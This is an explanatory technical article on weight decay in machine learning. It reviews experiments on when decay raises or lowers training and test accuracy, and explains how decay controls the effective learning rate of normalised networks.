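Tuning λ doesn't guarantee steady improvement for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with one precise input and one very noisy input, where no single λ suits both. Even with the best λ, test error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two.

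The following table shows results for the earlier linear model at the best λ. The test errors come from Hastie and colleagues' formula. In this model, the training error at the best λ equals σ⁴ divided by the test error.

| Weights per example | Test error, λ → 0 | Test error, best λ | Training error, λ → 0 | Training error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.59 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
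| 1.1 | 11.45 | 2.98 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.11 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 5.61 | 5.59 | 0 | 0.18 |

At 1.1 weights per example, the penalty cuts test error by about three quarters. At ten weights per example it makes almost no difference, because the smallest-norm fit is already nearly as good as the penalised one. Training error rises in every row, on both sides of the peak. Having more weights than examples changes how much a penalty helps on new data, but the monotonicity proof still applies, so a penalty cannot improve the training fit.

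### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Some positive λ is best in every row of the table. Hastie and colleagues show that this holds whenever the true coefficients are unrelated to the directions in which the inputs vary most. When most of the signal lies in those directions, the best λ can be zero or even negative, because the many low-variance inputs that carry no signal already act as a ridge penalty. Kobak and colleagues showed this in 2020, as *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) recounts.

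Suppose we add q inputs of pure noise to every example, each with mean zero and variance λ/q. If q is large, the noise adds about λ to the squared length of each example's input vector. The noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so the inner products between examples hardly change. Ridge regression with strength λ changes these quantities in the same way. The smallest-norm fit therefore gives the real inputs almost the same coefficients as ridge regression would, and uses the noise inputs to fit the remaining error, so its training error is zero. A new example's noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training examples, so fitting those errors barely affects its prediction, which stays close to that of ridge regression.

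*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives that if the noise inputs already supply a penalty of λ_w, the best λ to add is dσ²/‖β‖² − λ_w, where d is the number of real inputs. In the earlier example with a best λ of 125, noise inputs that supply a penalty of 200 would make the best added penalty −75.

Hastie and colleagues find that the best λ in their hidden-variable model is zero once the model is large enough, with 20 examples per hidden variable and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), Kobak and colleagues observed a negative optimum on real data. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that a zero or negative penalty can help in certain two-layer networks.

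A negative penalty rewards large weights, the opposite of weight decay, and doesn't improve the training fit. In a direction with s² = 1, setting λ = −0.5 gives a fitted value of twice the observation, which is as far off as predicting zero. Raising λ from −0.5 to 0 would lower the training error, so the rule that a larger penalty never improves the training loss holds only for λ ≥ 0, the range weight decay uses.

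### Model size and decay strength

Making a network larger can lower its best possible training loss. A wider network can usually compute any function a narrower one can, by setting the additional weights to zero, so its best possible loss is no higher. Raising λ in a network of fixed size adds no new functions, so it can't lower the best possible training loss.

In their double descent experiments, Belkin and colleagues found that training loss did not fall steadily with network size when they started all their fully connected networks from random weights. The lowest possible loss cannot rise as a network grows, so some of these networks had stopped short of their minimum. For networks too small to fit all the training data, starting each one from the trained weights of a smaller network produced a steady fall. A change in the training procedure, possibly including weight decay, could therefore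 lower the training loss.

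## When has weight decay raised training accuracy, and when has it not?

Weight decay can raise training accuracy only if the network would otherwise get some training examples wrong. Many small image classifiers reach 100% without it, so weight decay cannot raise their training accuracy. Training errors are more likely to remain when the dataset is large or when training uses data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters each image so that the network rarely gets exactly the same input twice.

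The best-documented cases come from four studies. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and commented on its weight decay. Li, Chen and Yang (2020) removed weight decay from most layers of a deeper network in *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay*. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks with and without weight decay, and D'Angelo and colleagues did the same with varying amounts of data. The table below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding weight decay.

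| Outcome | Network and data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | AlexNet, ImageNet | Higher, no figure | No separate figure | Krizhevsky and colleagues |
| Both rise | ResNet-50 with standardised weights, ImageNet | Much higher, shown as a curve | +2.04 (λ from 0.00001 to 0.0001) | Li and colleagues |
| Both rise | Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 with random crops | +0.08 | +1.56 | Zhang and colleagues |
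| Only test accuracy rises | Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 without crops | 0 (already 100%) | +1.29 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Only test accuracy rises | ResNet-18, repeated CIFAR-5m images | 0 (already 100%) | Higher, shown as a curve | D'Angelo and colleagues |
| Training accuracy falls | Inception V3, ImageNet without augmentation | −8.93 | +7.38 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Training fails | Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 with random labels | No convergence | Chance level | Zhang and colleagues |

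### Cases in which both rose

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, which had 60 million weights, on about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, or about 50 weights per image. They set λ to 0.0005 and wrote that weight decay "reduces the model's training error". However, they gave no error rates for a run without decay, so we don't know how large the reduction was or whether a different learning rate would have achieved the same. AlexNet also appeared three years before batch normalisation, so an explanation based on scale-invariant weights doesn't directly apply to it.

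The experiment by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers and about 25 million weights, on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Their version standardises the weights of each convolutional filter before applying it, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do weights of 10, 20 and 30. The convolutional layers are therefore scale-invariant, so shrinking their weights doesn't restrict the functions that the network can compute. If weight decay worked only by penalising complicated functions, removing it from these layers should make no difference.

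When Li and colleagues set λ to zero for these layers and left it at 0.0001 elsewhere, accuracy on the training set dropped severely. They attribute this to the effective learning rate, which falls as the weights grow. They also varied λ and measured accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which serve as the test set here:

| λ on the convolutional layers | Validation accuracy, standardised weights | Validation accuracy, ordinary ResNet-50 |
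|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 74.70% | 74.80% |
| 0.0001 | 76.74% | 76.54% |
| 0.001 | Training failed | 74.12% |
| 0.01 | Training failed | 47.67% |

With standardised weights, raising λ from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increased validation accuracy by 2.04 points, or about 1,000 more images classified correctly. There is no validation result for λ = 0, so the evidence that weight decay improves both accuracies comes from comparing training accuracy with and without decay, and validation accuracy at a higher and a lower λ.

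Two further experiments support the link between weight size and training and validation accuracy. When Li and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by 20 or 100 and kept the usual decay, both accuracies fell. They also replaced weight decay with a rule that shrinks large weights by a greater fraction than small ones. Under SGD, validation accuracy was 76.35% at a moderate setting of this rule and 73.23% at the weakest setting, where the weights could grow more freely.

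The small AlexNet of Zhang and colleagues is the only case in the table with all four numbers and a rise in both accuracies. With random crops, training accuracy was 99.82% without weight decay and 99.90% with it, and test accuracy was 79.66% and 81.22%. On the 50,000 training images, that is a drop from 90 errors to 50. Errors within one run all depend on the same random starting weights and batch order, so this difference could be due to chance, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent. With only one reported run per setting, we can't tell how much the count would change if the training were repeated. The drop of 40 is compatible with a small real effect, but is weak evidence for one.

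The 1.56-point gain in test accuracy is more convincing because it amounts to 156 of 10,000 images and the same network gained 1.29 points without random crops.

### When the network already fits the training data

Zhang and colleagues report seven pairs of CIFAR-10 runs, and the two runs in each pair differ only in whether they use weight decay. Their Inception network is a reduced version of a convolutional network with parallel pathways.

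| Network | Random crops | Training accuracy, without → with decay | Test accuracy, without → with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Yes | 100 → 100 | 89.31 → 89.05 |
| Inception | No | 100 → 100 | 85.75 → 86.03 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | No | 100 → 100 | 82.00 → 83.00 |
| AlexNet | Yes | 99.82 → 99.90 | 79.66 → 81.22 |
| AlexNet | No | 100 → 100 | 76.07 → 77.36 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | No | 100 → 100 | 52.39 → 53.35 |
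| Fully connected, one hidden layer | No | 100 → 99.80 | 50.51 → 50.39 |

Weight decay left training accuracy at 100% in five of the seven pairs. It raised training accuracy only in AlexNet with random crops, the only network that made training errors without it. In the fully connected network with one hidden layer, weight decay caused about 100 training errors where there had been none, a larger change than AlexNet's improvement.

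Test accuracy rises with weight decay in five pairs and falls in two, by 0.26 and 0.12 points. These falls are too small to show that decay did any harm, because two equally good networks tested on separate samples of 10,000 images would typically differ by about 0.4 points at 89% accuracy and about 0.7 points at 50%. The gain of 0.28 points for Inception without crops is equally uncertain. Zhang and colleagues concluded that weight decay and similar methods help when well tuned but are unlikely to be the main reason why networks predict well, because all the networks still worked without them.

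D'Angelo and colleagues varied how often training reused each image. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50 with about 11 million weights. The training sets were subsets of 10,000 to 5 million images from CIFAR-5m, a synthetic dataset that resembles CIFAR-10. Every run lasted 5 million iterations, which they describe as 500 passes through the smallest subset and one pass through the largest.

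After many passes through the training images, the networks reached zero training error with or without weight decay, but test error was lower with it. Since the networks fit every training image in both cases, weight decay must have lowered test error by changing which of the many classifiers with zero training error they learned.

With a single pass, weight decay seemed to speed up training slightly and led to slightly better accuracy. Every training image is then new to the network, so classical theory allows both accuracies to rise together. (Something similar happens in language models, where weight decay can lower the training loss.)

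### Cases in which training accuracy fell

Zhang and colleagues also trained the full-sized Inception V3 network on ImageNet. Without augmentation or any other regularisation, it classified 99.53% of the training images and 59.80% of the test images correctly. With weight decay, the figures were 90.60% and 67.18%. Decay thus added about 114,000 training errors but raised test accuracy by more than seven points, as the classical trade-off would predict. In both runs, the correct class was among the network's five most probable for practically every training image, so the additional errors were near misses.

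In both runs, test accuracy peaked partway through training and then declined. The peak was 72.57% with weight decay and 63.16% without, so early stopping would not have provided the same benefit as weight decay.

Augmentation is one likely reason that training accuracy fell in this experiment but rose for Li and colleagues on the same photographs. Inception V3 was trained on unaltered images and had almost fitted them without decay, so there was little room for training accuracy to rise. ResNet-50 was trained on random crops and flips, which are much harder to fit in 100 epochs. The two experiments also differ in architecture and in which layers used decay, so this comparison alone cannot show that augmentation caused the difference.

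Augmentation improved predictions more than weight decay did. With augmentation and no weight decay, Inception V3 reached 72.95% test accuracy. Adding both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised test accuracy to 77.84% but barely changed training accuracy, which went from 92.33% to 92.18%. Zhang and colleagues added the two methods together, so we can't tell how much weight decay contributed.

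Training on random labels tests whether weight decay makes fitting easier in general. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random class, so the networks could only memorise the labels, and test accuracy stays at chance however well they do so. On CIFAR-10, the small AlexNet fitted 99.82% of the random labels without decay but failed to converge with it. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted all of them with decay.

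The same small AlexNet therefore fitted the true labels about as well with weight decay as without, but could not fit random labels at all with decay. So even where weight decay helps training, it does not improve the ability to fit data in general. Zhang and colleagues observed that networks start fitting random labels later than true ones, because random labels at first don't move the weights in a consistent direction. Decay would keep shrinking the weights during this delay, which might explain why AlexNet failed, but they didn't test this.

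When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception V3 on ImageNet with random labels, weight decay lowered its training accuracy from 95.20% to 87.81%. Adding dropout as well raised it to 91.18%, which is odd because dropout normally makes memorising harder. They hadn't adjusted the training settings for random labels, so differences of a few points between these runs may have little to do with the regularisation.

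Datasets with some wrong labels lie between these extremes. According to classical theory, weight decay should lower training accuracy on such datasets and raise test accuracy, by keeping the network from fitting the wrong labels. *Explicit Regularization via Regularizer Mirror Descent* (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a heavily overparameterised network. With 25% of the training labels corrupted, SGD without decay fitted almost all of them and reached 80% test accuracy. With weight decay, training accuracy ranged from 70% at the strongest setting to 98% at the weakest, and test accuracy ranged from 67% to 80%, never better than without decay.

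A network that fitted exactly the correct labels would have a training accuracy of about 75%, which is within that range. Since test accuracy did not improve, decay evidently did not single out the wrong labels. With 10% corruption, test accuracy peaked at 80% with decay and 87.5% without. However, the paper used weight decay as a baseline for its proposed method, and test accuracy with decay varied erratically between settings. More careful tuning might have improved it.

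Higher training accuracy is not always desirable, because some training labels may be wrong. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and compared a fixed λ with one that changes during training. The changing λ left an additional 3.28% of the training images unfitted, about 1,640 of them, without reducing test performance. Many of these images had wrong labels. Both runs used weight decay, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding it.

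### When decay is too strong

If λ is large enough, the shrinkage outweighs the gradients and training fails. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the ordinary network lost nearly 29 points of validation accuracy when λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01. The version with standardised weights failed completely at λ = 0.001. According to Li and colleagues, some of its weights shrank so close to zero that the updates became too large for the computer to represent. With Adam, the standardised network failed at every λ they tried, even 0.00001. Their alternative shrinking rule avoided these failures with both optimisers.

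Weight decay affects the layers of a network unequally. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) trained a network with two scale-invariant layers and an ordinary output layer at a learning rate of 0.03, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1. The weights of the scale-invariant layers shrank much more than those of the output layer. Shrinking the output layer's weights makes the predictions less confident and raises the loss, so the gradient opposes the shrinkage. In a scale-invariant layer, the loss doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights, so shrinking them produces no such opposing gradient.

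In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two convolutional networks on three image datasets with six optimisers, varying the learning rate, momentum and λ across almost 3,900 runs. Some runs with strong decay did not train at all. Adam with an L2 penalty failed to train at every λ above 0.05, while AdamW still trained at such values. Zhao and colleagues were studying the geometry of trained networks, so they kept only runs with reasonably high training accuracy. Averages over those runs would therefore understate the harm strong decay can do to training.

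As weight decay (λ) increases, test accuracy can fall long before training breaks down. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) used AdamW to train a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders. The border colour matched the image's class 95% of the time, so the network could use it as a shortcut. On test images without borders, accuracy was highest with the weakest decay: 58–69% for λ between 0.001 and 0.01, 55–58% for λ between 0.05 and 0.3, and 26–44% for λ of 0.5 and 1.

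The best strength also depends on the architecture. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) compared twelve values of λ from 0.001 to 2.5 on CIFAR-10 with only 10% of the data in high resolution, using five random starts for each value. A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, improved rapidly as λ increased to about 0.05, then gradually declined. A convolutional network was much less sensitive to λ. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise found that moderate decay could give better results than none. Networks with very strong decay still generalised, but beyond some point all their weights collapsed towards zero.

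### The learning rate complicates comparisons

The benefit of weight decay depends heavily on the learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ, without momentum or augmentation. The following table shows the test error for some of these combinations, measured on a running average of each run's weights.

| λ | η = 0.001 | η = 0.025 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.15 |
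|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.0015 | 34% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.005 | 34% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.0075 | 37% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 10% | 9% | 13% |

At the smallest learning rate, weight decay brings no consistent benefit, partly because each step shrinks the weights by only a fraction ηλ, at most one part in 100,000. At that rate, λ = 0.0075 raises the error by four points. At η = 0.025, decay cuts the error from 17% to 10%. At η = 0.15, it helps up to a point, but with λ = 0.01 the error is 13%, the same as without decay.

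Raising the learning rate without weight decay has an even larger effect, cutting the error from 33% to 13%. An experiment that adds weight decay at one fixed learning rate may therefore show a large gain, no gain or a loss, depending on the rate. If the gain is large, a higher learning rate alone may produce part of it.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, Hernández-García and König (2018) removed weight decay and dropout from two convolutional networks but kept the original papers' training settings, which had been tuned with regularisation. A wide residual network with 36.5 million weights lost only 0.13 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100, which they considered insignificant. With heavier augmentation on CIFAR-100, it did slightly better without regularisation. A smaller network with 1.3 million weights did clearly better without regularisation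 on CIFAR-100, but its designers had not tuned the regularisation for that dataset.

In these cases, removing regularisation improved predictions, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of weight decay from that of dropout. The untuned settings probably disadvantaged the unregularised networks, since Hernández-García and König noticed that a higher learning rate gave better results when they trained without regularisation or augmentation.

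Averaging over many networks doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay either. *Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (2026) covers 3,938 combinations of network and training settings. Mean accuracy was 52.29% without weight decay and between 53.76% and 55.79% for the six positive values of λ, with the highest mean at λ = 0.00001. But the best result, 86.45%, came from a run without decay. The number of runs differed between values of λ, and the paper includes no significance test, so it describes these differences as observations, not evidence that weight decay had an effect. To find out whether decay itself improves the training fit, an experiment has to compare runs with and without it while controlling the effective learning rate.

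## How does weight decay speed up the fitting of normalised networks?

In a network with normalisation layers, weight decay can speed up training by keeping the weights small. The size of scale-invariant weights doesn't affect the network's output, but the larger they are, the less a step of gradient descent changes the network. Without decay they keep growing, so training slows down even at a constant learning rate. This explanation comes from van Laarhoven's *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), and experiments that control the size of the weights support it.

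### Why training slows down without decay

Let w be the weights before a normalisation layer. Because of scale invariance, L(cw) = L(w) for every positive number c.

Changing the length of w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. The gradient also gets smaller as w gets longer. If w is twice as long, the same small sideways movement turns it by half the angle and so changes the loss by half as much. In general, the gradient has size g/‖w‖, where g is its size at the point with the same direction and a norm of 1.

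A step of gradient descent therefore moves w sideways by ηg/‖w‖. For small steps, the angle in radians is this distance divided by the length of w:

turn per step ≈ ηg/‖w‖².

With η = 0.1 and g = 1, weights with a norm of 1 turn by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Weights with a norm of 10 turn by 0.001 radians, because the step is ten times shorter and the vector is ten times longer. The ratio η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. To first order, a step along the full gradient lowers the training loss by the effective learning rate times g², so the loss falls a hundred times more slowly at a norm of 10 than at a norm of 1.

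Each step also makes w longer. Since the step is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new squared norm as

‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖².

Squaring this expression shows that ‖w‖⁴ grows by about 2η²g² per step. If g stays constant and the weights start out small, then after t steps ‖w‖² is about ηg√(2t), and each step turns the weights by about 1/√(2t).

The learning rate does not appear in this last formula because a higher constant learning rate makes each step longer but also makes the weights grow faster, and in the long run the two effects cancel. Without decay, the learning rate must rise during training to keep the weights turning at a constant speed.

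### The balance between growth and decay

With weight decay, the new squared norm is

(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²g²/‖w‖².

Decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step, and the gradient adds η²g²/‖w‖². Long weights shrink because decay removes more than the gradient adds, and short weights grow for the opposite reason. The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ ≈ ηg²/(2λ).

Substituting this norm into the formula for the turn gives √(2ηλ) per step, whatever the value of g.

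With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and a constant g of 1, ‖w‖² is 10 at the balance and each step turns the weights by 0.01 radians. The table below compares this with training without decay, for weights that start close to zero.

| Step | Turn per step, λ = 0 | Turn per step, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 50,000 | 0.0032 | 0.010 |
| 500,000 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |

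Decay makes almost no difference at first. Without decay, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step at step 5,000, or about 13 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. This is the same speed that decay would maintain. By step 500,000 they turn a tenth as fast. The ResNet-50 that underfitted ImageNet without decay trained for about 500,000 steps, although its momentum and falling learning rate change the exact numbers.

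*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) also gives √(2ηλ) for the balance, and notes that earlier work had assumed the balance without explaining why training reaches it. In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) proved a version of the result that doesn't require g to be constant. If g stays between two bounds, ‖w‖² eventually stays between those bounds multiplied by √(η/(2λ)). This takes time proportional to 1/(ηλ), so weak decay may have little effect in a short run.

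Van Laarhoven's printed formulas for the equilibrium rate are √(η/λ) for SGD and ∛(η²/λ) for Adam with an L2 penalty. These imply that stronger decay slows learning, which contradicts his argument. His derivation makes ‖w‖² proportional to √(η/λ), and dividing η by this gives √(ηλ). The same correction gives ∛(η²λ) for Adam. His experiments agree with the corrected formulas. In a small batch-normalised network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was proportional to 1/λ for SGD and to 1/√λ for Adam, which keeps ηλ constant for SGD and η²λ constant for Adam. When he rescaled the weights to a norm of 1 after every step, λ barely affected test error unless it was very large.

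Adam-type optimisers divide each gradient by its typical size, so the length of a step hardly depends on g or ‖w‖. The turn is then proportional to η/‖w‖, and growing weights slow training less steeply than under SGD. For AdamW, *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives a turn at balance of √(2ηλ) times a factor that depends on how gradients are averaged and is about 0.23 at the usual setting. With PyTorch's default learning rate and decay, this turn is about 0.001 radians per step, but the decay per step is so small that the weights need tens of thousands of steps to approach balance.

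### Copying the weight norms

If decay works through the effective learning rate, it should matter mainly in the normalised layers, where it can't restrict the function the network computes. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with networks that had batch normalisation in every layer except the last. They trained the networks with decay on all layers, on the convolutional layers only, on the last layer only, and on none. Most of the improvement in test accuracy came from decay on the convolutional layers, and decay on the last layer had little effect. The result was the same for SGD and Adam.

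With SGD, weight decay raised the test accuracy of two convolutional networks, ResNet32 from 73.61% to 77.73% and VGG16 from 68.42% to 73.31%. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate in the first layer of ResNet32 fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled cuts in the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a ResNet32 without weight decay. After every epoch, they rescaled the weights of each convolutional layer to match the layer's norm at the same epoch in a run with decay. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions of a normalised network, so it can affect training only by changing how far later steps rotate the weights. The rescaling removed almost the entire gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the last layer removed the rest.

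*Norm matters*, also from 2018, reports a similar experiment that corrected the learning rate instead of the weights. The experimenters used the weight norms from a run with decay to adjust the learning rate of a run without decay, so that the effective rates matched. The two runs had similar accuracy throughout training. In another run, whenever the usual schedule would have divided the learning rate by ten, they multiplied the weight norm by √10 instead. This also gave similar accuracy, as expected if the effective rate is η/‖w‖².

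These interventions are strong evidence that weight decay acts through the effective learning rate in normalised networks. They are weaker evidence that decay improves the training fit, because Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR networks reached 100% training accuracy with or without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better test accuracy to gradient noise, which a higher effective learning rate amplifies.

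Zhang and colleagues do report one sign of faster fitting. In their large-batch experiments, the training loss did not reach zero without decay, and they suggest that decay may also speed up training. Decay also improved test accuracy more with large batches. It raised the accuracy of ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 by 11.5 points (from 65.38% to 76.87%) with batches of 2,000 images, compared with 4.1 points with batches of 128. Larger batches mean fewer steps per epoch, so a network whose weights change direction too slowly has fewer steps in which to fit the data. However, the paper doesn't give the training losses, and large batches also reduce gradient noise, so the larger gain may have more than one cause.

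The most direct evidence on training accuracy comes from Li and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 fitted its training images less well when trained without weight decay, and also when its starting weights were larger. The effective learning rate explains the second result too, because multiplying the starting weights by 20 divides the initial effective learning rate of the standardised layers by 400, and multiplying them by 100 divides it by 10,000.

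### Replacing decay with a learning-rate schedule

For scale-invariant weights trained by SGD, changing the learning rate can exactly reproduce the effect of weight decay. Li and colleagues prove this by comparing two runs, one with decay and one without, that start from the same weights and use the same batches.

Suppose that at some step the weights in both runs point in the same direction, but the decayed weights are p times as long as the undecayed weights w. The gradient in the decayed run is then ∇L(w)/p, and the next step gives

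(1 − ηλ)pw − (η/p)∇L(w).

Taking out the factor (1 − ηλ)p leaves

w − [η/(p²(1 − ηλ))]∇L(w).

This is an ordinary step of gradient descent from w with a different learning rate. If the undecayed run uses that rate, the two sets of weights again point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths is now (1 − ηλ)p. The argument then repeats at the next step. Since p starts at 1 and shrinks by the same factor every time, the learning rate needed after t steps is

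η(1 − ηλ)^(−2t−1).

Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, derived the same formula and extended it to SGD with momentum. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the learning rate has to rise by 4% per epoch of 391 steps to replace decay. After 200 epochs it would be roughly 250, about 2,500 times its starting value. Momentum makes the rise much faster. In a 32-layer residual network with a momentum of 0.9, Li and Arora replaced decay by multiplying the learning rate by 1.481 every epoch, a factor of more than 300 million over 50 epochs. The weights grew exponentially, but the network still trained normally because of its normalisation layers. When the schedule also reproduced the usual cuts in the learning rate, training and final accuracy were similar to those with decay.

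This equivalence explains how decay can improve the training fit without contradicting the monotonicity proof. That proof compares exact minimisers of the penalised loss, but Li and colleagues prove that this loss has no global minimum when the network is fully scale-invariant. Halving the weights leaves the training loss unchanged and divides the penalty by four, so it always lowers the total. The penalty can be as small as we like at any level of fit, so it doesn't trade off against the fit. If decay on scale-invariant weights lowers the training loss, the run without decay had a poor schedule for its effective learning rate.

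*FixNorm* (2021) objects that correcting the learning rate as *Norm matters* does requires the norms from a run with decay. This is a fair objection to copying norms, but the exponential schedule needs only η, λ and the momentum setting. *FixNorm* also points to a clear gap between runs with and without decay on the last layer. The effective learning rate of the normalised layers doesn't explain this gap, because the last layer usually has no normalisation after it.

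### Turning speed across layers

Since √(2ηλ) doesn't depend on g, all scale-invariant layers should turn at the same average speed under SGD, even if their gradients differ greatly in size. Kosson and colleagues found that the normalised layers of a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with a constant learning rate and momentum, converged to the predicted speed. The last layer, which isn't scale-invariant, turned somewhat more slowly because its gradient had an outward component that cancelled part of the decay.

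To test whether turning speed is enough to explain the benefit of decay, they removed decay from AdamW and controlled the speed directly. Their modified optimiser keeps the length of each unit's weight vector constant and scales the updates so that the weights turn by the predicted equilibrium angle on average. The table gives test accuracies. The figures in brackets are from runs with a slightly retuned decay setting, which the modified optimiser still uses to calculate the angle.

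| Network and data | AdamW | AdamW, λ = 0 | Direct control of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, batches of 128 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, batches of 2,048 | 91.5% | 90.4% | 91.4% (92.2%) |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% (72.5%) |

Direct control recovered most or all of the benefit each time. On a German–English translation task, removing decay made no difference, because the usual decay was too weak to bring the weights near equilibrium during the run. Imposing the equilibrium speed there made the translations much worse until Kosson and colleagues retuned the setting. The equilibrium formula therefore describes what decay does only if training lasts long enough for the weights to get near equilibrium.

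Kosson and colleagues also found that layers learn better when they turn at similar speeds. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the equilibrium speed depends on the size of the gradients. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the speeds of different layers varied by a factor of about 30, equivalent to a factor of about 1,000 in the learning rate. AdamW kept the speeds close together and was about half a percentage point more accurate. Forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds under Adam with an L2 penalty brought its accuracy roughly level with AdamW's. When they made some units turn faster than others, performance fell, and retuning the settings did not restore it.

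Under SGD, however, this balance between layers doesn't depend on decay alone. Without decay, the speed of 1/√(2t) doesn't contain g either, so layers with different gradients would eventually slow down together if each gradient kept a constant size. A single exponential schedule also reproduces the decayed path in all normalised layers, because the formula contains nothing specific to a layer. Decay mainly makes the starting norms stop affecting the layers' speeds sooner.

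Weight decay also changes how fast the weights move relative to biases and other parameters that usually have no decay. The speed of these other parameters depends on the learning rate η but not on the decay coefficient λ. Kosson and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with different values of η and λ but kept their product constant, so the weights' equilibrium turning speed stayed the same. Accuracy still varied considerably, and it fell when a high learning rate made the biases change too quickly. An exponential learning-rate schedule that replaces decay should therefore apply only to the scale-invariant weights, because the biases would otherwise also receive the enormous learning rate.

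### Damping in second-order optimisers

K-FAC is an optimiser that divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature, so it takes longer steps in directions where the curvature is low. For scale-invariant weights, the gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖ and the curvature to 1/‖w‖². Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step proportional to ‖w‖, which turns the weights by the same angle whatever their length. With K-FAC, the effective learning rate is therefore no reason to use weight decay on the normalised layers.

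When Zhang and colleagues trained batch-normalised networks on CIFAR-100 with K-FAC, weight decay on the normalised layers nevertheless brought significant gains, although decay on the layers without normalisation had the largest effect. With decay on all layers, the test accuracy of ResNet32 rose from 74.49% to 78.01% when K-FAC estimated curvature with the Fisher matrix, and from 73.70% to 78.02% with the Gauss–Newton matrix.

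Their explanation involves damping, a small constant δ that practical versions of K-FAC add to the curvature before dividing by it. Damping breaks the scale invariance of the turn. In terms of the direction of w, the optimiser now divides by

C + δ‖w‖²,

where C is the curvature at a norm of 1. As the weights grow, the second term takes over, and K-FAC loses its information about curvature.

Suppose C is 0.1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and δ is 0.001, the value Zhang and colleagues used. At ‖w‖² = 1, the divisors are 0.101 and 0.011, so for the same gradient K-FAC takes steps about nine times as long in the flatter direction. At ‖w‖² = 1,000, the divisors are 1.1 and 1.01, so K-FAC treats the two directions almost equally, as ordinary gradient descent would, and its steps in the flatter direction are about 90 times smaller than at ‖w‖² = 1. Weight decay keeps ‖w‖² small, so K-FAC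 continues to take longer steps in flatter directions.

Damping should matter more with the Fisher matrix than with the Gauss–Newton matrix, because the Fisher matrix shrinks as the network becomes confident in its predictions. In the first layer of a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues saw the Fisher matrix shrink by four orders of magnitude in 50 epochs, while the Gauss–Newton matrix only doubled. As expected, decay on the normalised layers helped more in the Fisher version. This result agrees with the derivation, but it is less direct evidence than the norm-copying experiment because changing the decay also changes the weights in other ways.

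### When decay makes training unstable

At the balance, the weights turn by √(2ηλ) per step even after the network has almost fitted the training data. In the earlier example, a fall in g from 1 to 0.01 would lower the balance value of ‖w‖² from 10 to 0.1 and raise the effective learning rate from 0.01 to 1. Decay takes about 46,000 steps, or nearly 120 epochs on CIFAR-10, to shrink the weights this much. If the learning rate stays constant, the steps may eventually become too large for the network to keep its fit.

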